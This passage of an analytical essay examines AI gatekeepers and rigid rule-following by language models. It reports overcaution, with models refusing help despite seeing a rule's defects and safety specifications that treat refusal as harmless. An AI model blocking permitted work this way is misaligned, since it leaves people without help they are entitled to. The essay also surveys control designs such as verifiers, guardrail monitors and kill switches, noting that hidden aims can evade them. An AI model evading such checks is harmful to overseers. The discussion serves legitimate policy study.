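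The models' verdict on the full list of rules conflicted with their verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57. Such a shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since lawyers also read each rule in light of the others. But a judge who does this has to explain it, whereas here a rule's effect changed without anyone deciding that it should.

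Part of that increase may be arithmetic. Liao and colleagues counted the list as broken if the model found any single rule broken. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its separate checks, and these errors are independent. Then the chance of at least one false report across 57 checks is

1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44%

The separate checks may sometimes be too strict, and the verdict on the full list may be more accurate. Nobody can tell from these data, because the rules come without correct verdicts to compare against. Still, a company that writes an absolute prohibition presumably doesn't want it to weaken when somebody adds a rule about being concise.

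Telling the models to go through the rules one by one did not reliably reduce the inconsistency. Making this compulsory reduced it in three models and increased it in two. Retraining a model to agree with its own separate verdicts worked much better, and rewriting the rules to state how they interact also helped.

### Whose discretion is it?

Discretion requires the ability to see why a rule shouldn't apply and the freedom to act on that judgment. Current models seem to have much of the ability. They often identify what is wrong with a rule, and when given a full case file they usually come close to the court's decision. Posner pointed out in a 2026 lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. This weakens the evidence from the models' discussions of bad rules, but it doesn't affect the results from the criminal cases, where the models were scored on outcomes.

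A model's freedom to depart from a rule depends on its training and instructions. Without special instructions, the models in *Blind Refusal* mostly declined to help even when they had discussed the rule's defects, which suggests that they had discretion but did not use it. Some of the leniency models show comes from wording or the length of a list, and should not count as discretion. The pattern may also change quickly, because the most rigid results come from models that companies have since replaced. However, GPT-5 was no less formalistic than GPT-4o.

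Instructions change how a model applies rules, but so far they tend to flip its decisions rather than adjust them by degrees. An official who hears the driver's story weighs the law against the emergency at that moment, and can weigh them differently for the next driver. Whoever instructs a model to follow the law, or to do justice, largely settles that balance in advance for everyone whose case it decides. Posner prefers to leave close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." With a model, people would have to argue about the instructions, which they can do only if they can read them.

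## Proposals for AI gatekeepers

The experiments on rigid rule-following used language models as advisers or judges. Several proposals would go further and let one AI system decide whether another may act at all. The classifiers on Fable 5 already do this for requests to one company's model, but the proposals cover almost anything an AI agent might do, such as moving money or running a power station.

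### A proof before the action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most demanding design. They think testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the one situation in which it fails. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to supply something closer to the calculations engineers produce for aircraft and nuclear plants.

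Their design has three parts. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town:

1. **World model.** This is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. For the dam, it predicts the height of the river for any gate setting and any plausible rainfall, and states how uncertain each prediction is.
2. **Safety specification.** This defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. For example, the chance of flooding the town in any year must stay below 1 in 10,000.
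3. **Verifier.** This program establishes whether the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. It may produce a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure.

The AI can't move the gates directly, because every output needs the verifier's approval. The verifier can check the whole system before anyone switches it on, or check each action as it comes. If a check fails, a simpler backup system takes over and moves the gates to a safe setting. Dalrymple and colleagues include the backup because disabling a controller isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car on a motorway.

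The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over a plan of 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand and to 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million.

The specification is harder still. A flood is easy to define, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, gave a sample rule that can be put roughly like this:

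P(someone suffers harm that they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

An AI that never did anything would satisfy this rule. If a hospital's AI withheld a drug and the patient died, the death wouldn't count under the rule, because doing nothing would have had the same result. The plan also calls for specifying what success at the task means, and the AI would fail by that standard. But a safety rule of this kind treats refusal as harmless, even though refusal can harm people like the driver on her way to the emergency room.

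Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every situation. Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, like those behind Fable's classifiers, reach only level 2. One alternative is a rule that demands more than safety requires. Such a rule makes proof easier but, like Anthropic's safety margin, blocks some harmless acts by design.

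The design has political advantages. Regulators and outsiders can audit a specification and argue about it, whereas nobody can read the exact rule inside a trained model. Rival countries could also check a proof without trusting each other, much as they verify nuclear treaties. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle the acceptable risks by "collective deliberation". These features answer the complaint that built-in rules hide who wrote them. The design helps less with making the rules visible, because most people can't read probabilistic logic any more than they could read Colorado's code.

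A proof also can't show that the specification is right. A verifier would have certified that Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by 26, even though the specification was wrong.

### Britain's change of course

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, adopted Dalrymple's plan for a system he called a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write the world models and specifications, and people would audit every change. Groups of affected people would discuss which risks were acceptable, and a formal process would determine whether each new system could go into use. Dalrymple recognised that specifications might leave out some of the people they affected.

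The larger aim was to persuade countries to run the most powerful AI only inside systems like this until the world had defences against rogue AI. Dalrymple thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than fifteen years and they could still earn at least 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring them.

ARIA has since given up much of that ambition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. Shortly before applications closed, the agency cancelled a competition to choose a machine-learning team. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine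 learning into tools that help AI agents write software and prove it correct.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million in funding and is still taking applications for cybersecurity work. It ends in late 2027. One early idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. Such a firewall would be useful, but it would not screen the actions of every powerful AI.

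Ammann takes the political problem seriously. As AI systems take over proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, because an error there undermines everything else. The revised plan lists contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge these systems, among the open research questions.

### An AI that judges but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, helped write the guaranteed-safety paper and has also proposed a gatekeeper of his own. His 2025 paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Bengio hopes this design will avoid the risk that a gatekeeper with its own goals might have a reason to let a dangerous action through.

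As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each action that an AI agent proposes. If the risk exceeded a harm threshold, the system would block the action or replace it with another. The Scientist AI could also suggest safer behaviour while developers train the agent. Bengio and colleagues don't promise complete safety, especially against an agent that hides its aims. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require restrictions on how developers build the agent.

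The Scientist AI relies on an estimate of risk, whereas guaranteed safe AI tries to obtain a proof. The Scientist AI could therefore work in situations that nobody can describe in equations. It might take the driver's emergency into account, which a speed limiter can't. But somebody still has to choose the risk threshold, and the cutoff is as sharp as the speed limiter's. If the Scientist AI estimates the risk of a bank transfer at 0.3%, the transfer goes through with a threshold of 1% and stops with one of 0.1%.

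Bengio's plan is gaining support, unlike ARIA's original one. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for an AI that would watch, judge and block models already in use. By September, the governments of Canada and Germany had given LawZero C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the same article, Bengio called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern AI, and he doesn't offer the guardrail as a substitute for politics.

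### Checking each act against the law

Another proposal would have software check an AI agent's actions against the law as the agent works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. They published it in November 2026. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent has permission to enter a company's database, but not who is legally responsible for what it does there. AULA would work roughly as follows:

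1. A registry records each AI agent as a legal object and ties it to a person or organisation that answers for it.
2. Lawyers and programmers attach digital legal documents to the agent, called smart legal instruments, which set out its authority and duties.
3. When the agent acts, software evaluates the act against these documents. A clause in them can bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply at that moment.
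4. If something goes wrong, a "legal kill switch" can end the agent's authority.

Suppose an agent drives a delivery van and a city lowers a speed limit at midnight. The agent would be subject to the new limit immediately, without anyone having to rewrite the van's program. This would address one weakness of built-in rules, which can lag behind the law they are supposed to apply.

Translating law into code remains a problem, as it was for the West Point students, and much of the law is vaguer than a speed limit. Courts often settle what a statute means only after a dispute, but AULA requires an interpretation before the act.

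Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of the harm automated decisions can do without proper legal control, and it is a good test of their own proposal. If someone had written the government lawyers' early advice into the system, the system would have blocked hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. But the department that wanted the scheme would probably have supplied the wording. The registry would at least have recorded who was responsible for the system, which the Royal Commission took a year to establish.

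### Rules inside the chip

A software gatekeeper cannot restrain people who run AI without it, so some researchers would build rules into the specialised chips that AI runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a set time, or have a remote kill switch. A chip could also erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues compare these chips with DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and think such narrow devices could be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

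A much more modest American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would require these chips to have a way of verifying their location before companies export them. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

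A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

If a chip only reports its location, officials decide what to do about it and the owner can argue with them, but a chip that shuts down outside an approved country enforces the rule automatically. It would stop a smuggler, but also a university that had moved its computers abroad with permission if nobody had updated the list of approved places. Neither kind of chip can easily distinguish a cancer researcher's model from a weapon designer's, so these rules are better at controlling who has computing power than what people do with it.

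### Who could change the rule

The four designs put the rule in different places, so different people would be able to change it.

| Design | Where the rule sits | Who can change it | What happens in exceptional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | A mathematical specification | People who audit each edit, ideally after public deliberation | A backup system takes over if a check fails |
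| Scientist AI | A harm threshold | Whoever runs the guardrail | Another action can replace the blocked one |
| AULA | Legal documents attached to each agent | Their drafters, and the lawmakers and courts whose law they apply | Courts can settle disputes afterwards |
| Location-locked chips | Hardware | Chipmakers, and governments that can give them orders | An official can grant permission, but someone must also update the chip |

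The backup system and the replacement action are sensible ways to deal with a dangerous AI, but they do little for a person with a good reason to do what the rule forbids. Dalrymple's plan lets affected people take part before a system goes into use, but it has no procedure for someone whose work later fails a check. Hart's point that nobody can foresee every situation applies to specifications as much as to statutes, so good deliberation at the start would reduce the need for appeals without removing it.

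### Perfect enforcement by AI

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents could bring about the perfect enforcement that worried Zittrain. Authorities now miss most minor offences because they have too few people to look for them. AI agents could find and penalise even the smallest offences by working faster than any human staff.

Kolt thinks this would end people's ability to resist unjust laws, including through civil disobedience, and gives the example of AI agents that police online conversation. It could also obstruct reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court heard them. Whoever controlled the agents would gain enormous power. A company could have them enforce only the laws that suited its business, and an authoritarian government could use them against its critics. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might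 enforce the law in ways nobody had chosen.

Kolt writes about agents that catch and punish offenders, whereas a gatekeeper stops the act and need not punish anyone. This difference weakens the point about reform, because a biologist whose request is blocked hasn't committed an offence and can complain to a newspaper without fear of arrest. But it strengthens the point about disobedience, because a gatekeeper that works prevents any breach that a jury could forgive or a court could consider.

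Kolt also warns that most legal AI agents will probably run on a few underlying models and so share the same biases. If every company used the same guardrail, a person wrongly blocked by one company would be wrongly blocked by all of them.

### When prevention is the point

Supporters of gatekeepers reply that they mainly want to prevent catastrophes, and that nobody needs a right to start a pandemic in protest. America learned from Prohibition because millions of people drank anyway, but a country can judge a ban on releasing smallpox without anyone breaking it. Punishment would come too late to help the victims, and no sensible jury would want to be lenient. For acts like these, perfect enforcement would be a success. I think this reply is right, and it also defeats the case for keeping enforcement inefficient.

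However, a gatekeeper can't recognise a pandemic in advance, so it has to block steps that might lead to one. Scientists take many of the same steps for good reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens DNA orders. It should reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and accept those that benefit people's health. To do so, it must establish that the risk of harm stays below a "conservatively specified bound".

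A scientist who is developing a vaccine may need part of a dangerous virus. If the system rejects her order, it applies somebody's judgment about how much risk vaccine research is worth. Reasonable people disagree about that, and a bound on risk that made sense one year may be too strict the next, once a treatment exists. She needs to know why the system rejected her order, to have someone consider her reasons, and to be able to argue for a different bound, but she doesn't need a right to disobey the ban on causing pandemics.

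The catastrophe reply does not justify denying her these things, but it does show that they carry risks. A full explanation could teach an attacker how to get past the screen, and an attacker could lie to a human reviewer or bribe one. The gatekeeper's owners may therefore have to keep some details secret and check applicants carefully, as Anthropic does for Mythos. Even with these precautions, an appeal route is much better than none.

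The reply also doesn't cover ordinary rules. A system like AULA would check agents against contracts, regulations and potentially all of the law, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophe. Once a company has installed a gatekeeper to stop biological weapons, it could easily add a rule about copyright or insults to politicians. Kolt's worries apply fully to these additions, even if nobody objects to the original rule.

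### A hundred dangerous requests a day

An invented example shows how much lawful work a gatekeeper could affect. Suppose it checks 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and it judges 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless requests correctly:

dangerous requests blocked = 100 × 99% = 99

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 1% = 99,999

It blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and one dangerous request still gets through each day.

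That could be worthwhile if the harm prevented is severe enough. If each dangerous request had a one in a million chance of killing a million people, blocking 99 of them a day would save 99 lives a day on average. Most people would accept 100,000 delayed requests for that, but few would accept them to prevent 99 illegal downloads.

The gatekeeper's owner could have a person review every blocked request. At five minutes each, that would take about 8,340 hours a day, or more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Weekend cover would raise the number to about 1,460. Each reviewer would review 96 requests a day and see a dangerous one about once every two weeks. After days of approving harmless requests, a reviewer might well approve the dangerous one too.

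Reviewing a request only when someone objects would take far fewer staff. If people objected to wrong blocks as rarely as YouTube's uploaders dispute Content ID claims, about 510 people would object each day, and six reviewers could handle their objections. But nearly 99,500 harmless requests would stay blocked.

AI agents make the problem worse because they take many steps to finish a task. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, an agent will complete a 100-step task without interruption only 37% of the time. If the gatekeeper blocked only 0.01% of harmless steps, the agent would do so 99% of the time. At that lower rate, the gatekeeper in the first example would block about 1,000 harmless requests a day, few enough for a dozen people to review them all.
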